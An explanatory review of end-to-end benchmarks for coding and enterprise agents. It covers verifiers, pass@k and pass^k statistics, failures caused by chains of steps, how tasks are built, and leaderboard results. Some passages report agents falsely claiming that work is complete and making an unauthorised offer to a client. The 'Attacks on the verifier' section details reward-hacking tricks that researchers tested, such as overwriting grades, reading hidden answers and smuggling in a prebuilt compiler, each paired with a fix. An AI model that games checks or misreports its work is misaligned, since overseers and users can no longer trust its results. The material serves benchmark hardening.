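# End-to-end benchmarks for coding and enterprise agents, and the failures that arise from tools and long chains of dependent steps

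## What an end-to-end agent benchmark measures

An end-to-end agent benchmark gives an AI system a whole task in a working environment, such as a code repository or a shop's customer records, and grades the state of that environment when the system finishes. Older tests of language models mostly graded one response to one prompt. HumanEval, a coding test from 2021, consists largely of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses real bug reports from large Python projects, where a fix can require navigating thousands of files.

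These tasks can take dozens or hundreds of actions, and a small mistake near the start can spoil everything after it, so a low score is hard to explain. The agent may have met a step it can't do, or it may be able to do every step on its own but fail when each has to build on the last. Much of what follows is about how to distinguish these two explanations.

### One refund, four calls

An invented task can introduce the vocabulary. A customer tells an online shop that she has returned the kettle she bought in June and wants a refund. Her account shows two kettle orders, one from March for $55 on a debit card and one from June for $40 on a credit card. The shop always refunds the card used for the purchase.

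A language model on its own can only produce text. To handle the request, it needs tools, which are anything it can call to read or change its surroundings. Here, the tools are four functions of the shop's order system. An agent is a model working in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness (sometimes "scaffold"), keeps this loop running until the model stops. It also offers the model the tools, passes on its calls and manages the text the model sees.

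| Call | What it needs | What comes back or changes |
|---|---|---|
| find_customer | the email address on the message | a customer number |
| list_orders | the customer number | the March and June orders |
| quote_refund | the order number and the item | the amount due and the card that paid |
| issue_refund | the order number, the amount and the card | a new record in the refund table |

Each call needs a value that the previous one supplied, so the agent cannot reorder them or run them side by side.

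The environment is everything the agent's actions can affect: files, databases, applications, and the people it messages. In a benchmark, the customer is usually a second language model given a short description of who she is and what she wants. Benchmarks set in offices simulate co-workers the same way, and the term "simulated colleague" covers both customers and co-workers. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including every message, call and result. The verifier is the program, rubric or model used to judge whether the run succeeded. For the refund, a short program would be enough. It would check after the run that the refund table has exactly one new record, for $40 to the credit card for the June order, and that nothing else has changed.

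An agent benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses, and changing the harness can change the score. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.3-Codex through the same sequences of coding tasks in two harnesses. The model fully completed 9.6% of the tasks in OpenAI's own harness and 12.5% in OpenHands, an open-source one.

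### The reply and the record

Suppose the fourth call returns an error because the order system is busy, but the agent still closes the conversation with a friendly note saying that $40 is on its way to the customer's credit card. A grader who reads only the note sees the right amount, the right card and a pleasant tone, but the refund table has no new record. If the agent had instead picked the March order, the table would have a record for $55 on the debit card, and the note about "your kettle refund" would look just as good to that grader.

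Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. A false completion report is an agent's statement that work is finished when the verifier finds that it is not. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, read a sample of 2,157 final reports from nine recent models on long coding tasks. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement.

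Customer-service benchmarks therefore grade the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each task in *τ-bench* so that the shop's rules and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final database. The reward for a run is the product of two terms, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as an amount. Detours in the conversation and extra lookups do not affect the reward. Because this grading requires no subjective judgement, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the benchmark to study consistency. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications, instead runs unit tests on the final state, and according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) these also check for unintended changes. An agent that refunded the kettle correctly but also changed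 the customer's address would fail under either scheme.

An agent can reach the correct final state without following policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that policy requires, and the database would look the same. In the kettle case, an agent could skip the identity check and still leave a correct record. A sample refund evaluation from Anthropic checks the agent's actions as well as the final state. To pass, the agent must resolve the ticket, process the refund, call the identity check, and keep the amount to $100 or less.

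### Tests for code, and credit for half the work

Code needs another kind of verifier because many different programs can be correct, so there is no single correct final state to check for. For example, a coding agent might have to repair the shop's refund function, which rejects every partial refund. One test requests a $40 refund on a $100 order. It is called a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. Other tests check that full refunds go through and that nobody can claim the same item twice. These are called pass-to-pass tests because they pass on the old code and must keep passing. An agent that deletes all the function's checks will pass the first test but let customers collect twice. This is a regression, which means that something that worked before the change is broken after it.

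For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails before the repair and passes after it. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing features still work. The imbalance can be far greater in other benchmarks. The average task in Deng and colleagues' benchmark has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the repair. OpenAI explains that a repair in SWE-bench counts only if both sets pass, and that the agent sees neither. Hiding the tests makes it harder for the agent to write code that satisfies them and does nothing else. Writing such code would be a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade without doing the intended work.

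Under all-or-nothing scoring a single failed test sinks the task. Partial credit measures how far the agent got, and Deng and colleagues build theirs from two fractions:

recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here "required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests, "fixed" is how many of them now pass, and "broken" is how many pass-to-pass tests now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. An agent that fixes 8 of 10 required tests and breaks 3 others has a recall of 0.80, a precision of 9/12 = 0.75 and a score of about 0.77, whereas all-or-nothing scoring would give it zero.

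Whether a benchmark scores individual steps or whole tasks can change how capable a model looks. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model that Zeng and colleagues tested, passed 56.8% of individual steps but only 18.5% of whole tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps. Which figure matters more depends on whether partial success is useful. A codebase with eight of ten new features working has some value to its owner, but the kettle customer gets no refund if only three of the agent's four calls are correct.

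### Repeated runs

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report pass@k, pass^k or both. The first is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. A programmer who can test five candidate repairs and keep the one that works can use pass@5, but pass^k is the better guide for a shop that answers each customer once and needs consistency.

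If an agent has made n runs of a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The reasoning is a matter of counting. C(n, k) is the number of groups of k runs that one could draw from the n, C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups made up entirely of failures, and C(c, k) is the number made up entirely of successes.

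If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs on a task and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. Only one group consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or about 0.99. Thirty-five groups consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29. The same ten runs therefore show that the agent almost always solves the task within three tries and that it solves the task three times in a row less than a third of the time.

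Skipping the counting and putting the observed rate of 0.7 into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 0.973. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut gives estimates that are consistently too low. The matching shortcut for pass^k, 0.7³ = 0.343, is too high on average, because cubing raises the estimate more when the observed rate is above the true rate than it lowers it when the observed rate is equally far below.

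Both figures are averages over tasks, and very different agents can have the same average. An agent with a 70% success rate might have a 70% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve 70% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0.70. Actual agents fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes an agent running GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

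In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a test of office work, the best agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% all three times. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of being solved on each run, the last two figures would be about 97% and 32%. So the agent's failures come partly from tasks it rarely solves and partly from inconsistency between runs.

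### How long is a task?

Claims that agents fail on "long" tasks depend on a measure of length, or horizon, and researchers use several that do not agree.

The simplest measure of a task's length is the fewest actions it requires. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the number of effective actions an optimal agent would need. In its example, finding and buying headphones under $200 on a website takes eight, regardless of how many extra clicks an agent makes. By this measure the refund has a horizon of four, and an agent that calls list_orders fifty times has done a short task badly.

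The number of dependent stages can be smaller than the number of actions when parts of the work are separable. If the kettle customer also wants a new phone number on file and an end to the newsletter, the task needs six actions, but the two extra ones require only the customer number, so the longest chain is still four. A stage can also be much bigger than an action. In the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, each stage is an engineering request with a budget of two to four hours, and it starts from the code the agent left after the previous one.

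The best-known measure is human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that duration. The 50% time horizon is the task duration at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It describes how difficult the work is for people who are new to the project, and an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time. METR excludes work that splits easily into pieces because it regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as repeated one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task.

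The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. One approach that METR (2026) tried suggests that correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant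 model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

None of these measures can substitute for the others. A clerk would finish the refund in a few minutes, yet all four of its actions depend on one another. An engineer can spend a day tracking down a bug that takes a one-line edit to fix.

### When the chain itself is at fault

A whole-task score does little to help locate a fault. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), written by two engineers for Google, describes developers who run an end-to-end benchmark, see the overall result shift slightly, and cannot tell why. Finding the cause requires examining individual steps, with a definite criterion for deciding which failures the chain of steps caused.

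An interaction failure is a failure at a step that the agent can do when given that step alone, with correct inputs and the environment in the correct state. Because agents vary from run to run, "can do" has to mean a success rate. Suppose an agent issues a refund correctly in 99 of 100 trials that start with the right order number, amount and card. If it fails at that step far more often in full runs, the extra failures come from what happened earlier in those runs.

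In the refund example, this can happen in at least two ways. First, the agent may choose the March order at the second call. The third call then correctly returns $55 and the debit card, and the agent issues exactly that refund. This is an inherited failure, because the agent handled the last step as well as it ever does, but an error from an earlier step was still present when it began. Second, every earlier result may be correct, but the customer said at the start that she wanted to approve the amount before any money moved. After a long exchange about delivery dates, the agent issues the refund without asking her. The agent does ask first if it is given the last step afresh with her condition stated beside it.

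Some failures look similar but have other causes. Suppose the customer paid partly with a gift card and partly in a foreign currency, and the agent miscalculates the split eight times in ten even when it starts from the correct order. The step is too hard for the agent, so a shorter task would not help.

A longer task can also have a lower success rate even if no step is harder. If each of the four calls succeeds 95% of the time regardless of what came before, the whole refund succeeds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Length alone is enough to explain the lower rate when the success rates of the isolated steps, multiplied together, predict the success rate of the full task.

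One run can contain both an ordinary slip and an inherited failure. If the agent chooses the March order when both orders are correctly listed, that may just reflect the second call's usual 5% risk of error, and the wrong refund that follows is inherited. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the run has already failed because of the slip, so the inherited failure doesn't lower the success rate further. Whole-task success drops below the product of the steps' individual success rates only if steps fail more often in sequence than alone even after every earlier step has passed, for instance because the agent has lost track of a condition or has written code that works but is hard to extend. Counting failed steps will therefore show more damage from the chain than counting failed tasks.

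An agent may also fail because the verifier is wrong. The customer might accept store credit, as the policy allows, while the verifier checks only for a payment to her card, so a correct run fails. Testing the verifier with a known correct solution exposes the problem. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

Applying the criterion requires an experiment that many benchmarks do not include. Zeng and colleagues found that agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Inherited failures would produce that pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks with no inheritance. They list as future work trials of isolated steps, each starting from a correct solution to the earlier ones. Deng and colleagues ran this comparison, giving agents the same coding tasks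 once from correct code and once in sequence on the agents' own code. Scores fell from over 80% when starting from correct code to at most 38% in sequence. The difficulty of the separate tasks cannot account for a drop of that size, but the comparison does not by itself show how much of the loss came from inherited defects and how much from agents doing new work worse.

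## How tasks, environments and graders are built

A failed run is evidence about an agent only if the task was possible, the environment worked and the grader was correct. Researchers have to ensure all three before they test any agent, and how they do this affects what the scores mean.

In a coding task from Zeng and colleagues, an agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs code) for the programming language Lua, then updates it for four later versions of the language in turn. In an office task from Barres and colleagues, an agent works for a day as programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show that evening, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule and deal with an advertiser who had planned a gathering around the show.

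### Where the tasks come from

Every Lua version from 5.1 to 5.5 has a reference manual and an official test suite. Zeng and colleagues made each version one step of the task, and the same manual determines both what the agent is asked to do and what the tests check. This helps prevent a common fault where tests check for something the instruction never mentioned. OpenAI's reviewers had found many mismatches between instructions and tests in SWE-bench. Lua's history also provides realistic changes in requirements. Version 5.3 introduced a separate integer type that alters some numeric results, so the agent must change behaviour that was correct one step earlier without affecting the rest.

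All 69 tasks in the benchmark follow a documented progression, such as the releases of a database engine or the stages of moving an old web application to newer software. Most software projects don't have a specification for every stage, but they do have a commit history, the list of changes that developers saved over time. Single commits make poor tasks because many only fix a typo, while a release can bundle hundreds of changes. The history also records when each change arrived, but not which earlier changes it depended on. Suppose developers rewrite a shop's payment code on Monday, repair the search page on Tuesday, and on Wednesday add refunds that use the new payment code. The refund change depends on the payment change, but neither depends on the search repair.

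Deng and colleagues built a pipeline called DeepCommit to recover these dependencies. It groups commits into milestones, each a coherent piece of development, and links the milestones in a graph with no loops. The work proceeds in six stages:

1. Software collects the main-branch commits between two releases and drops those that touch only documentation, configuration or tests. For each remaining commit, it finds which earlier commits last changed the same lines.
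2. A language-model agent picks "seed" commits, usually fewer than 20, that introduce a new theme and have many later commits depending on them.
3. Further agents add related commits to each seed, using shared files, dates and linked discussions. A coordinating agent settles competing claims so that every commit belongs to exactly one milestone.
4. If a commit in one milestone depends on a commit in another, the pipeline links the two milestones. An agent also looks for dependencies that leave no shared lines, such as a call to a function in a different file.
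5. An agent splits oversized milestones and merges very small ones into their neighbours.
6. Agents rebuild the project by applying the commits in the order of the graph, starting from the old release. When a commit will not apply, they usually add a missing dependency, and sometimes move the commit to another milestone.

The result is 98 graded milestones from seven projects, with 109 dependencies between them. An agent receives each milestone once it has submitted all of that milestone's dependencies. DeepCommit does not always group commits as people would. For one release of scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, it tended to split features that spanned several parts of the code, whereas human annotators grouped commits by the purpose of the work.

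A commit history also lacks a clear statement of what the developers set out to do. Deng and colleagues had an agent write the requirements from the finished code, and people then revised 71% of them. Of the revisions, 39% removed hints about how to write the code and 31% removed hints about the tests. Most of the rest fixed vague or inaccurate requirements.

Office work seldom comes with a public history and a test suite, so Barres and colleagues generated their tasks. The researchers chose the occupations, the situations and the kind of difficulty each task should pose, and coding agents wrote 3,354 candidates. An automatic filter for quality, diversity and difficulty passed 510. The researchers reviewed all 510, spent at least two weeks revising the most promising, and kept 100, each of which had votes from two researchers.

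A third approach is to build tasks from work that people gave an agent in practice. *RealClawBench* (2026) uses logs from OpenClaw, a developer agent in everyday use. It turns each suitable session into a standalone instruction, a cleaned copy of the starting files and an automatic verifier. A session is suitable only if it has a recoverable intent, reconstructable files, a checkable outcome and content that is safe to publish. These conditions exclude many of the vague or private requests that agents receive, so the tasks are real but not a representative sample of use.

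Sessions from inside a company are harder to publish because the files may contain customer records or business plans. Some benchmark builders keep such tasks private and release only their method. Keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training, but outsiders cannot inspect a disputed failure, correct a faulty verifier or test a new model themselves.

### An environment that behaves the same way twice

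Coding benchmarks usually run in containers, which are packaged copies of an operating system with a fixed set of files and programs. The container for the Lua task includes the tools for writing Java, the language the agent must use, but has no internet access, so the agent cannot download a finished interpreter. Before the first step, the harness copies in the Lua 5.1 manual, the official tests and some sample programs. Before each later step, it adds the next version's material to whatever the agent left. The fourth step's instruction includes the sentence "Make it implement Lua 5.4 instead of the release it implements now."

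DeepCommit's environments need more repair because reordering commits produces versions of the code that never existed. The code may not compile, or a test may call a function that has not been added yet. An agent therefore writes instructions for building each container and checks that the code builds and that the testing software can find the tests. Across the benchmark, the software found 3,563 of the 4,090 tests named in the commits, or 87.1%. The missing tests may cover behaviour that no other test checks. Deng and colleagues also ran every test suite three times and dropped tests whose results varied, at most 16 in any project.

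Simulated people are harder to reproduce than files. If the station's sales manager answers promptly in one run and never in another, a difference in the agent's score may reflect the manager's behavior more than the agent's. Barres and colleagues use a program called the orchestrator to control when the simulated colleagues act. A language model writes the sales manager's messages, but it gets a turn only when something the agent sent or changed reaches the manager or when the task's script calls for it. A message from one simulated colleague to another does not prompt a reply. Each turn by the agent's model advances the simulated office clock by 30 seconds, however long the computation takes, and most of the day passes when the agent chooses to wait.

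The same actions at the same simulated times therefore trigger the same scripted events. The wording still varies, because fewer than a third of the messages that colleagues send unprompted have fixed text. The setup is also less realistic, because colleagues cannot hold a live meeting or discuss the agent's work among themselves.

After each run, software checks that the scripted events happened as written, and voids the run if they did not. In a trial with three different models playing the colleagues, this check removed 12 of 810 runs. Nine lost their connection to the agent's model provider, two had a colleague change a line it should have sent word for word, and one lost some of the colleagues' turns. Barres et al. found no significant change in any agent's score when they changed the model playing the colleagues, but the trial had only 30 tasks, so a change of several percentage points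 could have gone unnoticed.

### Reference solutions and deliberate mistakes

A reference solution shows that a task is possible and that the verifier accepts at least one correct answer. Every step in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark has a reference solution, and some are long. For example, the solution to the first step of a task to write a PHP interpreter is about 37,000 lines.

In tasks that require faster code, the agent's version must give correct output and run faster than the researchers' reference version. Of the steps that failed, 88.2% gave correct output but were too slow. This matters when asking whether later steps inherit errors, because a slow but correct function doesn't give the next step a wrong answer to build on.

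For each task, Barres and colleagues write a reference workday, which must pass every check, and about seven deliberate wrong paths (690 wrong paths in all), because a reference solution alone cannot show that the verifier rejects bad work. In the television task, the advertiser writes at 16:05 to ask whether the show will still air at nine. On the reference path, the agent replies that it will not and that the sales manager will call. On one wrong path, the agent promises a replacement next Thursday at 9:30, although the sales manager has not agreed to it. Barres and colleagues use the task only if the verifier passes the reference reply and fails the promise.

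Of the benchmark's 566 checks, 92.8% fail on at least one wrong path. The designers have shown that the remaining checks, about 41, accept good work, but not that they reject bad work. Zeng and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea. Their tests for each step's new requirements include cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that changes nothing gets no credit.

### What different verifiers can see

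A verifier's form depends on what it has to examine. Four forms cover most of the benchmarks here, and each tends to miss particular kinds of errors.

| Verifier | Evidence it uses | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | what the code does when it runs | a feature that stopped working | working code that is hard to extend |
| Final-state check | records and files after the run | a refund to the wrong card | a promise that the agent later withdrew |
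| Check for a forbidden action | messages and changes during the run | an offer made without approval | harm that the task's author did not foresee |
| Expert rubric | the finished work, the agent's method, or both | a web page that ignores the company's design rules | a flaw that the judge overlooks or approves |

The Lua verifier runs the official test suite and a set of programs whose correct results come from the standard interpreter. It interacts with the agent's interpreter only through the command line, so an unusual but correct design can pass. The few checks that Zeng and colleagues apply to source code enforce rules stated in the instruction, such as which programming language to use. The agent can run public sample programs while it works, but most of the graded cases are hidden. Because the tests cover only external behaviour, a badly organised interpreter can pass at version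 5.1 and cause problems only when the agent has to extend it.

Business software is well suited to checks on the final state. *StarHarness* (2026), a study of how to improve agent harnesses, describes two benchmarks that use them. EnterpriseOps-Gym runs database queries on ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT support, to check whether the right records changed. AutomationBench tests facts about the state of 47 simulated business applications. Unlike τ-bench's comparison of the whole database, checks on selected facts can ignore harmless differences, but they can also miss damage to records they don't cover.

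The final state may not show the order of events. If the agent offers the advertiser a replacement slot and withdraws the offer an hour later, the schedule at the end of the day is correct, but the advertiser has already read the offer. Barres and colleagues write 28.6% of their checks as prohibitions. Each comes with examples of what should pass and fail, and a note of where the agent could have learned the rule. The rule for the replacement slot is in the advertiser's contract, which is among the agent's files.

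A simple program would struggle to tell an offer from a sentence explaining that no offer is possible, so a language model judges these checks. The model must quote its evidence, and software confirms that each quotation exists. Human reviewers who had not seen the verdicts agreed with the judge on 93.1% of checks and with one another on 90.4%. But a run must pass every check, so small errors add up. After discussing their disagreements, the reviewers failed 8 of 73 runs that the judge had passed and passed none that it had failed, so the benchmark's published scores may be somewhat high.

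Much of the judge's accuracy comes from the written checks. When Barres and colleagues instead asked five models whether the agent had handled the day well, four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs the judge had failed. The models also approved the two runs in which the strongest agent had made an unauthorised offer to the advertiser, every time they read them.

Some work has no single correct result and no short list of forbidden acts. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested rubrics for two such jobs: building web pages from 33 designs in Figma, a design program, and making 183 chapters of animated or narrated teaching material. For the web pages, experienced engineers wrote a guide to the workflow and tied the grading criteria to visible events. One criterion is whether the agent saved the design's colours, fonts and spacing in a file before it built the page components.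 A judge can check the record for that file, but would have to guess whether the agent "planned well".

Gupta and Chandwani had three judge models score the same 92 web-page runs with two sets of rubrics, one written by a language model and the other by experts. They measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 with the model's rubrics and 0.60 with the experts' rubrics. The experts' rubrics also had four criteria instead of eight, so expertise may not explain the whole gain. Agreement was highest on whether the agent had tested its build (0.67) and lowest on the structure of its components (0.34), which is more a matter of taste.

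Agreement among model judges does not show that their scores are correct. On individual runs, the judges' agreement with a human expert had a kappa of only 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the working method. They agreed with the expert that one of the three main agents was weaker than the other two. Such scores may support a broad ranking, but they are poor evidence about why a particular run failed. The agents were also given the workflow guide that defined the grading criteria, so the method score partly measures how closely they followed it, and an agent that produced a good page another way could lose marks.

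### Attacks on the verifier

A verifier for code has to run what the agent wrote, and that code can interfere with the grading. Zeng and colleagues tried reward hacking on their own verifiers and added a check for each attack that succeeded.

One attack targeted a task in which agents must speed up BoringSSL, a cryptography library. The submission stored each result and returned the stored copy when an input repeated. The timing program reused inputs, so it recorded a 194-fold speedup on an encryption function, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input slightly on every timed call so that stored results can't be reused.

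Other attacks went around the tests altogether:

- In a task to build a file server, a background process replaced the grade with a pass. The verifier now sends the grade through a channel that the agent's code cannot write to.
- In a task to write programming tools for the Go language, the submission read the expected answers from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. Graded code now runs from an account without permission to open those files.
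- In a task to write a compiler for the data format Protocol Buffers, the submission hid a copy of the official compiler in a compressed file and unpacked it during the build. The verifier now searches inside compressed files.
- In a task to modernise a web application, a configuration setting switched off the warnings about outdated code. The verifier now collects the warnings inside the running program, where the setting has no effect.

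In the Lua task, test programs use the command "assert" to stop with an error when a result is wrong. An interpreter whose assert never fails would run every program to the end and appear to pass, so the verifier includes programs that a correct interpreter must stop. The verifier also rebuilds the interpreter from the agent's source code and ignores any prebuilt program left in the workspace.

Memorisation is harder to block, because the original projects are public and a model may have seen their code in training. Zeng and colleagues looked for copying in simdutf, a text-processing library. In the median step, 9% of the substantial lines that agents added also appeared in the original project, and the maximum was 21%. Some of those matches are coincidences, but copied code with new names or formatting would not be counted.

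The researchers devised these attacks themselves, so the list does not show how often agents cheat, and other attacks might also work. Undetected cheating is especially misleading in a chain of steps, because the verifier passes code that does not work, the next step builds on it, and the resulting failure looks like difficulty with long tasks.

### Human review, and which tasks to keep

Automatic checks cannot determine whether a task is fair. In the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, software engineers with at least five years' experience reviewed every task twice. In the first review, they asked whether each step was a real unit of progress that fitted its time limit. In the second, they compared the instruction with the verifier and looked for any graded behaviour that the agent could not have known about.

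Deng and colleagues used a strong coding agent to find gaps in the instructions. The agent attempted each milestone from correct earlier code, and annotators examined the tests it failed and added any missing convention that it could not have inferred. After several rounds, leading models scored 80% to 90% on the separate milestones. These high scores are partly a result of the editing. They show that agents can do most of the work when they start from correct code, as a comparison with chained runs requires, but they don't measure how hard the work would be with ordinary instructions.

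The same editing could introduce a bias. An instruction might omit a convention that is obvious from the correct code but may be absent from code the agent wrote itself, and the instruction would then be adequate only in the isolated test. The annotators also replayed each project's full sequence of milestones to catch such gaps. A second round of revisions changed milestone scores by at most 2 percentage points, far less than the drop between isolated and chained runs.

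For the office tasks, two reviewers read each task and records of agents attempting it, and judged the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. Barres and colleagues then had an agent search for defects. A separate quality-control team upheld 209 of the agent's 367 complaints about the tasks, and the researchers fixed those defects. Finally, 54 professionals did 36 of the tasks. They explained why they had missed 286 of the checks, and for 204 of these they said they would, or probably would, have met the requirement in their own job. This suggests that most of the expectations are reasonable, although the participants had to learn about an unfamiliar company on a clock running eight times faster than normal.

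For every task that Barres and colleagues kept, at least one of four models had failed at least once during development, and for 46 of the 100 tasks, all four had. Removing easy tasks leaves more room to distinguish strong agents, but it lowers absolute scores. Suppose an agent always passes 800 of 1,000 candidate tasks and passes each of the other 200 half the time. Its success rate is 90%. If researchers run every task once and keep only the 100 or so that it fails, its expected score on the new benchmark is 50%, even though the agent has not changed.

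The best agent's 68.2% on these tasks therefore does not estimate how much everyday office work it can do. The selection may also skew comparisons between agents in favor of models that played no part in it, because the researchers chose the tasks partly for other models' weaknesses. Three of the four models used in the selection were among the eleven that Barres and colleagues later evaluated, and the fourth was an earlier version of another of the eleven.

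## Results on single long coding tasks

In the simplest end-to-end design, an agent receives one coding task and the verifier grades the result once, when the agent stops. Scores on the best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, rose from about 2% to 95% in under three years. Researchers have since built benchmarks with much longer tasks, and the leading models still fail these often enough for differences between the models to be measured.

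### SWE-bench, from 2% to 95%

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from 2,294 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests). In 2023 the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that software engineers had checked for fairness. By June 2026 two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, resolved 95.0% and 95.5% of the subset, according to Agentpedia, which took the figures from Anthropic's own test report.

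OpenAI had already retired the subset in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) treats the decision as the most visible sign of a wider problem with faulty answers and with models that had seen the solutions in training. Small differences between top scores also mean little. Digital Applied (2026) notes that 99 of the 100 results on one leaderboard were self-reported, and that one model's score varied by 5.2 points across three harnesses, about the gap between 95% and a perfect score.

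### Hours at a terminal

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, which the agent does through a command line. The first version, from May 2025, had 80 tasks, including configuring networks, analysing data and fixing security holes. Each task has its own container, a human-verified solution and a set of tests.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. A run either resolves the task or fails. On the October 2026 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 64.8% (± 3.1 points), followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%.

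Scores depend heavily on the benchmark's version. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the announcement of a coding model, gives results for six recent models on two versions. They all scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1, but ranged from 20% to 58% on version 4. SWE-2 ranked first of the six on version 2.1 and fourth on version 4.

Fixes to a benchmark can also change an agent's score. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness rose by 12.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault: outside software had changed since the task was written, correct solutions ran out of time or memory, or the tests did not match the instructions. A time limit that is too short is especially misleading in a long task, because it can make the agent look unable to sustain its work.

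For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with generous resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Leading models now rarely run out of time. The team also removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved five times out of five. A change in the first digit of the version number means agents must rerun the tasks, while a change in the second means only that the verifiers have changed and old runs need regrading. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* had moved to version 4.1 by November 2026. Any run that would have passed by reward hacking scores zero there.

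Agents that process more tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) do not necessarily resolve more of these tasks. Across all of version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 processed 21.6 billion tokens and resolved 12.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol processed 1.5 billion and resolved 58.2%.

FrontierSWE has a longer time limit and more open-ended tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit. One task is to rewrite git, the program most developers use to track code changes, in the programming language Zig. Others are to decode speech from recordings of brain activity and to train a weather-forecasting model. Each run is scored from 0 to 100%, and the published score is the average of five runs per task, averaged over all tasks.

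Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reported that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task on the benchmark's first version and failed almost every task. On version 2, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 62.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month. It also doesn't show how much agents improved between versions, because the 69.9% includes partial credit and is not the share of tasks solved.

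### Building a whole program

In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, the agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and study example inputs. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's printed output exactly matches the original's on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them.

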